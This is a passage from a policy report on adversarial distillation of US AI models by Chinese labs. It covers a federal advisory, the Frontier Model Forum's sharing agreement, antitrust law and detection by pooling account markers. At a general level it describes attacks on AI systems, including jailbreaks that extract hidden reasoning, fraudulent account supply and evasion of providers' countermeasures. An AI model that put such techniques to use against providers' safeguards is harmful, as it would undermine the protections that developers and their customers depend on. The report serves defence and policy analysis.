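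DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which was already a better reason not to treat it as the price of building V3. SecureWorld observed that the agencies had used the company's own number against it without offering an independent calculation.

Moonshot's list has a different flaw, which is that it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone download, run, modify and commercially use the model, and it doesn't ban training a competitor on the outputs. Moonshot could have run GPT-oss-20b on its own computers, without an account, a proxy or a promise to OpenAI, and distilling it that way would not be adversarial. It would be adversarial if Moonshot had used a copy hosted by a cloud company and broken that company's terms, but nothing in the entry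 suggests this.

The list also names one model twice, since "Nano Banana" is the popular name for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It includes GPT-3 too, a 2020 model whose original versions OpenAI had withdrawn by early 2024, more than a year before the agencies say Moonshot's campaign began. CyberScoop reported that Moonshot had distilled 18 US models, but that figure counts entries rather than separate models or violations. Analysts may have copied every American model name they found in some Moonshot code or configuration file. That is only a guess, but it would explain the mixture, including why a freely available model appears beside Claude Fable 5.

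None of this affects the central charge against Moonshot, that it used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic does not sell Claude to Chinese companies, so Moonshot could not have had permission. The government should still correct the list. If a security team at Anthropic searched the stated period for DeepSeek's use of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would find nothing, because no customer had the model yet. And if the government penalises one of these companies, the company's lawyers will probably start by challenging the dates.

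### What an advisory can add to a company's own logs

A model provider sees every prompt its customers send, along with their accounts, payment details and timing, so it knows far more about traffic on its own service than a federal agency could put in a public document. It has much less information about what its customers do elsewhere, who is behind a reseller, or where the answers go.

The advisory helps with the first of these gaps. A provider that closes a group of accounts may conclude that it has stopped a campaign when the operator has only switched to another provider or to a cloud service that resells the same model. A provider that knows distillers switch automatically has reason to look for the same behaviour arriving by another route. The agencies also listed warning signs, including new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and groups of accounts with similar registration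 and payment details. They classified the distillers' methods using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and added four methods that the catalogue lacked. Security teams at different companies can use this classification to describe what they see in the same terms.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will already know most of this. It is more useful to smaller developers, cloud companies and services that sell access to many models through one API. These businesses handle some of the traffic but have had less reason to study distillation. The agencies marked the document TLP:CLEAR, which means recipients may share it without restriction, so all of these companies can use it.

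Distillers can also read public advisories, which limits how specific the advisories can be. The signs SecureWorld summarised are patterns of behaviour that honest customers sometimes share. A company testing its product may send thousands of similar prompts, and a new business customer may use its full allowance on the first day. To be confident, a provider would rather have an identifier before closing an account, such as a payment card, a network address or a broker's name. But if an agency published those, the distiller would replace them within hours.

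The market in accounts shows why private intelligence could be more useful. Lawfare described suppliers who register or acquire Anthropic accounts in bulk and provide foreign phone numbers for text-message verification. When a provider demands proof of identity, the suppliers produce fake documents. If that fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the check in person. The provider's records may then show a real person with a genuine passport, and better analysis of those records will not reveal who bought the account. An agency that had identified the supplier, or obtained the supplier's customer list, could tell the provider what its checks had missed.

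Agencies can share some of this in unclassified form. The labelling system that includes TLP:CLEAR also has restricted levels, which let an agency send unclassified details to a few named recipients and forbid them to pass the details on. The NSA could use a restricted level to give affected companies a list of suspect accounts without revealing how it got the list. It is not publicly known whether the three agencies produced a restricted companion to the September advisory.

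The advisory meets most of the test set earlier for the first promise. It named three labs that Anthropic's February report had not, and it described methods that no single provider could fully observe. It helps companies least with finding or closing accounts, because each provider must still work out which of its customers are distilling.

The agencies also asked companies to share some information among themselves by comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers. SecureWorld noted that the agencies did not specify who would organise this or what legal protection participants would need. The request fits Kratsios's second promise, to help companies coordinate, better than his first. Sharing among companies would also leave out information that only intelligence agencies can obtain.

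One example is whether a defence has worked. The agencies recommended that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but they also reported that Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for detecting such countermeasures. A provider sees only the distiller's requests, so it may not be able to tell whether the distiller is training on the altered answers or has noticed the change and is discarding them. An agency with access to the distiller's internal messages could find out and tell the provider in confidence, but a public advisory would also reveal to the distiller that someone was reading its messages.

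## How the labs share information through the Frontier Model Forum

When Kratsios promised to help US companies coordinate against distillation, the leading developers already had a private channel for warning one another. It runs through the Frontier Model Forum, under a voluntary agreement its members signed a year before the memo.

### The members and their agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list on the Forum's *Publications* page. Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed the same six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June.

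The founders wanted the Forum to set up trusted ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. Its staff spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections of an information-sharing agreement with the members' experts and lawyers, and all the members signed it in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes small trials before the signing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other firms. Those trials used material the companies were publishing anyway, but the agreement also lets them exchange information they would rather keep confidential.

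It covers three kinds of information. The last column of this table applies them to distillation, which the Forum does not mention in its own examples.

| Kind of information | What it covers | What it could include in a distillation case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks | A prompt that makes a model reveal its hidden chain of thought |
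| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including the likely actors and their technical traces | Proxy accounts, the networks and payment cards behind them, and the lab suspected of using them |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks | Evidence that a distilled model has gained such an ability |

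Most information about a distillation campaign would count as a threat. But the members limited the agreement to major risks to national security and public safety, and a company that merely loses customers to a cheap imitation does not obviously face one. The Forum's February 2026 brief on adversarial distillation presents it mainly as a way for dangerous abilities to spread without their safeguards, which could bring it within the agreement's scope. The safety argument therefore has practical as well as rhetorical value to the companies, because without it distillation would look like a commercial dispute and fit poorly into the agreement.

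### How a report travels

The Frontier Model Forum described its procedures in its *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 and in a brief published on 12 May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Both explain what members may share and how recipients may use it, but give much less detail about how a report gets from one company to another.

Suppose Google discovers a prompt that makes Gemini write out its full reasoning. No rule requires Google to tell anyone. If Google decides to share the prompt, it first has to check that the information belongs to one of the three categories, which it does because the prompt is a jailbreak. Google then sends it through the Forum's confidential system, built to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum tries to connect the technical teams that work on each problem, so the report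 should reach people at Anthropic or OpenAI who can test their own models for the same weakness.

Recipients may use the report only for nine listed purposes. Several are useful against distillation, including building profiles of threat actors, detecting unauthorised access and strengthening safeguards against known attacks. A company may also generate synthetic training data from what it learns, but only to fix a known safety gap. It may not use the report to improve its products in other ways. For example, if Google's report showed which of Gemini's skills distillers wanted most, Anthropic could not use that to decide which skills to give the next Claude.

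This restriction makes it easier for competitors to be candid, but it is hard to enforce because a company cannot make its engineers forget what they have read. The Forum has not said how it checks compliance.

The Forum has not published a deadline for passing on a warning, a standard format, or a rule on whether all six members receive every report. It is unclear whether its staff read the reports or only run the system that carries them. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the advocacy group's safety index, called the details of implementation and use unclear. The May brief answered the question about use but left most of the other questions open.

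Labs need to share information about distillation quickly. A jailbreaking method may keep working for weeks, so a report about it is still useful after a few days. A list of proxy accounts or network addresses loses its value much faster, because the operator can replace them. An exchange that is fast enough for jailbreak reports could be too slow to help a company close accounts.

In February the Forum reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and in May it said this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. It did not say how many reports members had shared or give an example involving distillation. The most specific result it described was a set of resources for handling biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, including guidance on how models should respond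 and datasets for testing them. Those resources are a reasonable sign that members share useful material about misuse, but they don't show whether members can trace a distillation campaign together.

The May brief also separated information sharing from incident reporting. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies a government authority, usually because a law requires it after certain kinds of events. Information sharing is voluntary and continuous, and it goes in several directions. The Forum warned that companies would share less if doing so could trigger a duty to report. At a NIST workshop two days later, the Forum said it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

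That warning limits how the government can help. If a federal agency joined the members' exchange, a company might first ask its lawyers whether warning a competitor about suspicious accounts would also mean notifying a regulator. The government can avoid this by sharing its own intelligence with the members without automatically receiving everything they tell each other.

### The news of 6 April

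On 6 April 2026, seventeen days before Kratsios signed his memo, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun working together against Chinese competitors. The three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that violated their terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Bloomberg attributed this to "people familiar with the matter".

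Some later accounts made the information sharing sound more official. Two days later, FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) said the three firms had "announced plans" to detect Chinese copying and report it publicly. The Forum's list of publications contains no such announcement, and its May brief on information sharing does not mention distillation, although it appeared five weeks after the news.

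OpenAI has since acknowledged sharing information about distillation. On 20 November it published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post about its defences and their lessons for the rest of the industry. An automatically generated summary, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), reported that OpenAI was banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation and sharing indicators of attacks with the industry. The summary does not name the Forum or any company that received the indicators, so it does not support Bloomberg's more specific account of a joint effort by three labs.

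Some companies were in contact before the April news. The industry partners that Anthropic cited in February had confirmed some of its attributions. This helps even when it uncovers no new accounts, because a second company with separate records can catch a mistaken attribution. Anthropic did not say whether it had told its partners whom to look for, which would make the check weaker.

Chinese state media took the Bloomberg report as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", as quoted in Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). The three companies have a commercial reason to cooperate, but that does not rebut the charge of fraudulent access.

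### Why pooling helps

Sharing information helps the labs detect a distiller that keeps its activity on each service low enough to look ordinary. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in their September advisory that Chinese companies spread their operations over several providers and routes "to avoid single-point detection".

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a distiller controls 200 accounts that each send 500 requests a day, or 100,000 in total. It divides the accounts among three labs and a cloud company that resells several labs' models. Each of the four providers groups accounts that seem to belong to one customer and investigates any group that sends more than 40,000 requests a day.

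| Provider (invented) | Accounts | Requests a day | Share of the alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 60 | 30,000 | 75% |
| Lab B | 52 | 26,000 | 65% |
| Lab C | 48 | 24,000 | 60% |
| Cloud reseller | 40 | 20,000 | 50% |
| All four | 200 | 100,000 | 250% |

No provider investigates, although the whole campaign is two and a half times the alarm level. Lab A could lower its alarm level to 20,000 requests, but it would then flag 300 groups of accounts. One would belong to the distiller and the other 299 to honest customers, such as software companies testing their products. Lab A doesn't have enough staff to examine them all.

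The four providers instead compare the payment cards and network addresses behind every group that sends at least 20,000 requests a day. Lab A finds that four of its 300 groups share these markers with groups at all three other providers. Three are honest companies that buy from several suppliers, and the fourth is the distiller. An analyst can read samples from all four in a morning, and finds the same prompt template repeated thousands of times in the distiller's group. The other providers find that template in the matching groups on their own services.

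Pooling also makes it harder for the distiller to recover. If Lab A alone closes its 60 accounts, the distiller can move those 30,000 daily requests to the other three providers, 10,000 to each. Lab B would receive 36,000 requests a day, Lab C 34,000 and the reseller 30,000. All three would still be below the alarm level, and the campaign would continue at full size. If the four providers close the accounts together, the distiller has to buy new ones everywhere before it can resume.

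The example depends on the distiller reusing some cards or networks. A distiller that bought separate cards and connections for each provider would leave no matching markers. The providers could still compare prompts and timing, but they would have to show each other more of what their customers write, which raises harder privacy and legal questions. A match can also mislead, because a card shared by a transfer station's accounts identifies only the reseller.

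It is not publicly known how often distillers reuse markers across companies. Anthropic found shared payment methods within its own service, and its partners' observations suggest that operators sometimes leave recognisable traces on several services. This evidence makes comparing markers worthwhile, but it is too limited to predict how many campaigns the comparison would expose.

Companies can also warn each other by publishing what they find, which reaches everyone but takes longer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, described an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, so a developer relying on the post would have learned of the campaign almost three months after it began. A private exchange could shorten that delay if the company that finds a campaign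 reports it before finishing its investigation.

### What the Forum asked of Congress

In his June testimony, six weeks after the memo, Meserole set out what the Forum wants from the government. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, so he presented his points as priorities and did not ask for a particular law.

He wanted officials to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's agreement and the voluntary arrangements that many developers have with federal bodies such as CAISI. He argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. In April, FDD had instead urged the administration to speed up its planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. But FDD also reported that a senior CISA official had said in February that the centre had no timeline.

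Meserole's position was more practical at that point, because the Forum's exchange was running and the federal centre did not exist. It also suited the Forum, which would lose influence if a government centre took over the work. But existing relationships mostly connect the largest companies, so a government that relied on them alone would leave out many of the businesses that distillers use.

He also asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, adding in a footnote that guidance on adversarial distillation "would be especially valuable". This is the best public evidence that legal doubt was still limiting what the members shared two months after they reportedly began to cooperate. He wanted similar clarity about sensitive information that companies volunteer to agencies, including when the government might have to make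 it public. A lab that describes its detection methods to an agency would not want a distiller to obtain them through a records request.

His remaining request was for channels to favour "signal rather than volume", meaning a small amount of information that recipients can act on. The Forum's May brief explains that a company flooded with reports that lack context may miss the important one, and that a vague mandate can leave nobody responsible for passing on important information.

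This does not fit well with the September advisory's call to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators, which resell many companies' models. In the invented example, each of the four providers has only a group of accounts below its alarm level, which it would not consider a signal. The campaign appears when they compare hundreds of such groups. If members share only what already looks important, they will miss the campaigns that distillers have spread most carefully.

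The companies can achieve both aims if they separate the comparison from the warnings. Each could send coded versions of its card numbers and network addresses to a trusted party, which would compare them and return only the matches. Analysts would then receive four cases instead of 300, and no company would see a competitor's full customer list. The Forum would be well suited to host the comparison because its members already trust it with confidential material. It has not said whether it does anything like this.

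The government could also send the Forum what it knows about account suppliers, so that all six members could search for them at the same time. In its May brief, published nearly three weeks after the memo, the Forum said only that it was working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". The link between the two channels was therefore still a plan when Kratsios promised to strengthen coordination. Neither the Forum nor the agencies have since announced that the link is in place.

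Meserole also argued against distillation on safety grounds, concluding that no effort to secure critical infrastructure would be effective unless the country also dealt with distillation. This conclusion goes too far, because a water company that repairs its software is safer whichever model an attacker uses, and attackers also misuse American models directly, as Meserole described.

### Who is missing

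The most notable company outside the Forum is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. The September advisory lists its Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled and its Grok Code Fast-1 among those that Moonshot distilled. A campaign that used Claude, GPT and Grok would leave evidence at three companies, but only Anthropic and OpenAI could compare theirs through the Forum. xAI's agreement with CAISI links SpaceXAI to the government, so a federal agency could warn it about a distiller even though the Forum's members could not do so under their agreement.

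API aggregators are missing too, although the agencies singled them out as a route that removes identifying details from requests. When a distiller uses one, the lab may see only the aggregator's account. The aggregator holds the customer's card and address, and without those the lab has little to compare. The same applies to smaller cloud companies that resell access.

The largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are better placed because they belong to the Forum and also sell other developers' models through their cloud services. In principle, they could contribute evidence from both businesses. The Forum has not said whether members' cloud divisions take part, and the agreement concerns risks to frontier models, not cloud security in general. Including those divisions would probably be the quickest way to follow the agencies' advice, because their companies have already signed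 the agreement.

The Forum knows that its membership is a limitation. In February it planned to try voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier developers, and in May it repeated that it wanted to include them. Its publications page, whose latest entry is from 31 July 2026, shows no new member and no report on such a trial. Companies tend to share less candidly with a larger group, particularly one that includes a fierce competitor. OpenAI might hesitate to describe its defences to SpaceXAI because of its legal fight with Musk. Sharing only account and network markers would avoid most of that problem.

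Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The same three companies reportedly joined forces against distillation in April. The new body could set common rules for checking customers' identities, but companies would still need to exchange live evidence to trace a campaign that is under way.

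## What the law lets rival labs tell each other

Antitrust law is the main obstacle to Kratsios's second promise, to help US companies coordinate against distillation. The law probably allows most of what the labs want to tell each other, but their lawyers want more certainty. In 2015, Congress passed a statute that settled a similar doubt about companies sharing cybersecurity information. That statute may also protect warnings about distillation, depending on how the distiller got access and what it took.

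### How courts judge exchanges between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors can use shared information to reach or enforce such an agreement. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told each other next month's API prices, each could raise its own with less fear of losing customers to the other two.

Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good results. They judge most exchanges of information under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show first that the exchange harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. If neither side has won by then, the court weighs the harm against the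 benefit.

Suppose one lab tells two others which payment cards were used for 60 accounts it has closed for fraud. A plaintiff would struggle to show harm, because the card details wouldn't reveal the lab's prices or plans. The Law Reform Institute, which campaigns for clearer rules in this area, wrote in Just Security that such narrow sharing "would likely survive" the rule of reason.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) supports that view. Builders had contracts that let them buy the cement for a particular job at a fixed maximum price. Some signed with several manufacturers for the same job to collect extra cement when the price rose. The manufacturers exchanged details of these contracts to catch them, and the Court held that sharing information to prevent fraud was not an unlawful restraint of trade. The manufacturers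 also exchanged information about customers' credit, but each decided for itself whether to extend credit.

National security is a weaker defence than fraud. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would lead to unsafe buildings, because the rule of reason concerns effects on competition. The labs need the safety argument to bring a distillation report within the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but in court they would do better to cite fraud.

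Applied to distillation, these principles give roughly the following order, from the safest exchange to the most dangerous.

| What the labs share or agree | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cards, network addresses and registration patterns of accounts closed for fraud | Low | Technical facts with little commercial value |
| Prompt templates and jailbreaks used in an attack | Low | Help each lab defend its own model |
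| The name of a suspected reseller | Low to moderate | Lawful as a warning if each lab decides alone what to do |
| A joint plan to hide or alter models' answers | Uncertain | May also make the product worse for honest customers |
| Full customer lists | High | Show competitors whom to approach |
| A joint decision to refuse a reseller | High | Could be an illegal boycott |
| A joint delay in releasing a model | High | Restricts output, which may be illegal per se |
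| Future prices | Very high | Makes price fixing easier |

### Why company lawyers hold back

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole, the Forum's director, telling Congress that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they had not discussed how to counter it. The distinction makes legal sense because countering a distiller could involve agreeing on what to sell and to whom, while identifying one mostly involves exchanging facts.

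The same article, published in August 2026, overstates the case when it says that US companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop distillation. Bloomberg Law had reported in April that three of them were sharing information, and IAPS described them as exchanging technical indicators "on an ad hoc basis". The labs evidently share some information about attackers but have no joint defence.

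Under the rule of reason, whether an exchange is legal depends on the facts of each case, so a researcher who wants to warn a competitor may have to wait for a lawyer to review the message. A list of proxy accounts can be useless by the time the review ends. The lawyer has little reason to take a risk, since the competitor gets most of the benefit of the warning and the lawyer's own company shares the legal risk. A private plaintiff that wins an antitrust case can recover three times its losses.

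If several labs compare payment cards and wrongly match an honest software company to a distiller, that company could lose access to all the leading models on the same day. It might then sue, since it would have a real injury and reason to suspect a boycott. The labs can reduce this risk by investigating matches before acting on them and by each deciding independently whether to close an account.

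In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000 and which lawyers used to rely on. The agencies said the guidelines did not reflect later case law and were partly based on outdated policy statements, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). They published no replacement and told businesses to review "the relevant statutes and caselaw", as quoted in American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*.

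The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complained in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) that smaller companies are worse off because they have fewer lawyers. It asked for safe harbours, which are categories of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge, based partly on market power and industry concentration. That would help startups, but it might exclude the largest labs, which have most of the evidence about distillation.

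### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies also once worried that warning each other about hackers might break antitrust law. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to block the institute's plan to exchange cybersecurity information, according to Nextgov's *Justice, FTC offer new encouragement for information sharing* (2014). On 10 April 2014 the department and the FTC extended that reassurance to everyone, saying they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing.

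The 2014 statement distinguished technical from commercial information. Sharing incident reports, threat signatures and alerts was generally acceptable, but sharing future prices and business plans was not, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Cybersecurity Information Sharing*. But a policy statement describes only how the agencies intend to use their own powers. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that it did not protect companies from liability, the protection many of them wanted most.

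Congress provided that protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act). Under 6 U.S.C. 1503(e), private companies do not break any antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. The exemption applies to private lawsuits as well as federal enforcement, and to state antitrust law where that law is consistent with federal law.

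The 2015 sharing act does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of price information, customer lists or future competitive plans. So even if the act fully covered distillation, the labs could not rely on it to agree not to serve a particular reseller.

### Whether distillation is a "cybersecurity threat"

The exemption applies only if the information concerns a "cybersecurity threat" or a security vulnerability. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. The definition excludes conduct that "solely" breaches a consumer product's terms of service or licence.

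A distiller clearly acts through an information system, and its access is clearly unauthorised if it uses false accounts. An attack on confidentiality is harder to establish, but labs try to hide the full chain of thought from every user, so a prompt designed to extract it attacks the confidentiality of information inside the system. The campaign against Gemini that Google reported in February fits the definition well.

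An ordinary answer is different, because the lab sends it to the customer on purpose. If MiniMax asks Claude for code and receives it, it's hard to say what confidential information MiniMax has taken. Anthropic could argue that no answer was meant for MiniMax, since it does not sell Claude to Chinese companies, or that millions of answers together reveal something about the model that a single answer does not. Both arguments are reasonable, but a careful lawyer would not rely on either.

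The exclusion for consumer terms is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Labs usually sell API access under commercial terms rather than consumer terms. The exclusion also covers only conduct that "solely" violates consumer terms. It applies to someone who opens one ordinary subscription under their own name and breaks only the rule against training a competing model, but not to someone who opens 500 subscriptions with forged identity documents. Conduct outside the exclusion must still meet the main definition.

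Labs might also be able to rely on the protection for information about "a method of defeating a security control". Identity checks keep barred users out, so the tricks that account suppliers use to pass them might qualify. However, the code defines a security control as something that protects confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the answer again depends on what the distiller has compromised.

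Just Security's August article concluded that the 2015 sharing act, which focuses on traditional cybersecurity, does not cover the current AI risks. That seems roughly right for the bulk collection of ordinary answers, but the act does seem to cover attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Many campaigns involve both, and a lab that catches an account trying to extract reasoning can probably share that account's details under the act, whatever else the account collected.

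### An act that keeps expiring

Even this partial protection is temporary. The 2015 sharing act has lapsed twice, including briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it to 11 December in a short-term funding bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The act was still in force in early December, days before the new expiry date.

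The White House and industry both want a longer renewal. Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

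If the act lapsed, it would still protect companies for what they had already shared, but new exchanges would lose the exemption. Congress renews the act for ten weeks at a time, so a lab cannot rely on it when planning a permanent system for comparing accounts.

### Privacy, export controls and public records

Antitrust guidance would leave other legal problems unresolved. Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* warned in its summary of the 2014 statement that companies sharing threat information must still follow international, federal and state privacy law. This is a serious concern for AI companies because people put medical questions, legal problems and their employers' documents into prompts. Transfer stations mix these people's requests with those of distillers. The identity documents behind a suspicious account may also belong to a real person whom an account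 supplier recruited.

CNAS suggested that companies share "hashed prompts", according to Just Security. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two labs that receive the same prompt compute the same code, so they can find the match without showing each other the prompt. But changing one word changes the code, and a distiller's prompts often repeat a template with a different task in each, so the labs would have to separate out the template before hashing it. Hashing also protects phone numbers poorly, since a computer can hash every possible number and look for the match.

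The 2015 sharing act requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. This is a sensible rule for sharing information about distillation, whether or not the act applies. Labs can usually warn each other by sharing card details, addresses and a prompt template, without the conversations.

Meserole also asked for guidance on export controls. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in California, and the leading labs employ many foreign researchers. In 2026 the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. The lawyers' caution is more justified for technical reports than for account data, because a detailed report on how a model produces its reasoning might contain controlled technology, while a list of payment cards is very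 unlikely to.

The labs also worry that distillers could obtain information the labs send to the government, because anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies can withhold confidential business information, but the requester can challenge that decision in court. The 2015 sharing act gives stronger protection because it exempts threat indicators shared under it from disclosure. That exemption depends on the same definition of a threat, so the uncertainty about ordinary answers affects what labs can safely tell agencies as well as each other. The Model Theft Act would create a separate confidential channel for reports to the government.

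### The requests for guidance

On 23 February 2026, the day Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation, the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidance on collaboration should contain. The Law Reform Institute requested a joint statement, modelled on their 2014 statement, confirming that narrow cooperation against distillation and other AI security risks raises no antitrust concern. It wanted Congress to then pass a statute, as Congress did in 2015. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others also asked for guidance on AI security.

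A comment from the International Center for Law & Economics cited Anthropic's view that clearer antitrust treatment "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Lawfare suggested a modest form of clarification, with the antitrust agencies confirming that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Lawyers would then know that such work is not automatically illegal, but they would still have to assess each exchange.

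The agencies were still revising their guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and had issued nothing on AI security by August. A senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. No written guidance on distillation was public by early December.

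This delay is hard to excuse. The agencies already have a model in the 2014 statement, and a version for distillation could be a few pages long and would need no new law. Issuing it is the most direct way for the administration to keep Kratsios's second promise. It would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, but a judge would probably give some weight to the agencies' view that sharing fraud markers is harmless.

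The Forum could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge an activity that a company or association is planning. Just Security objected that these letters often take months, too long for an urgent warning. But the Forum could request one letter covering a standing exchange of account markers, then use the exchange for every later warning. The Electric Power Research Institute did much the same in 2000. It is not publicly known whether the Forum has applied. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, according to the summary of the piece.

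### The case against a broad exemption

Some members of Congress want to go further than guidance. On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two members of the House, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information about six kinds of AI security risk or help each other counter them. One of these risks is distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. The bill would also protect agreements to delay developing or releasing a model. The Law Reform Institute contributed to the bill and supports it.

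Just Security argues for including delays because a distiller needs only one good teacher model. If Anthropic limits a new model to trusted customers while OpenAI sells a comparable one to everybody, Chinese labs can distil OpenAI's. A coordinated delay could protect both models for longer, but it would also deprive honest customers of both, the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

Most of the opposition concerns such delays. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One mentioned a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal an outdated law.

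The administration is also suspicious of AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that in October the administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Ferguson had said in August that competition among model developers already looked healthy, citing almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, an agreement to slow those releases would put that competition at risk.

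The critics' case against protecting joint delays is strong, but little of it applies to sharing payment card details and network addresses. Combining the two in one bill makes the information sharing, which is less controversial, harder to pass. The bill does include safeguards that would require companies to prove they acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk, and to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay.

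Those safeguards could also weaken the protection for ordinary warnings. A lab that stops distillers protects its own revenue, so a plaintiff could argue that security was not its only purpose. And when a lab first notices a group of suspicious accounts, it may not know whether the user is in China. A narrower law would work better. Congress could amend the definition of a cybersecurity threat to include large-scale use of an AI model through fraudulent accounts, and keep the existing bans on boycotts and on sharing prices or customer lists. The labs could then exchange fraud markers before they knew who was behind the accounts.

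## How companies detect and blunt distillation campaigns

Kratsios's third promise was to work with industry on best practices against distillation. The September advisory contains the closest thing to such guidance, but the three agencies that issued it named no company as co-author. No fuller federal guide was public by early December 2026, so companies rely mostly on their own methods and on academic research.

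### The advisory's three recommendations

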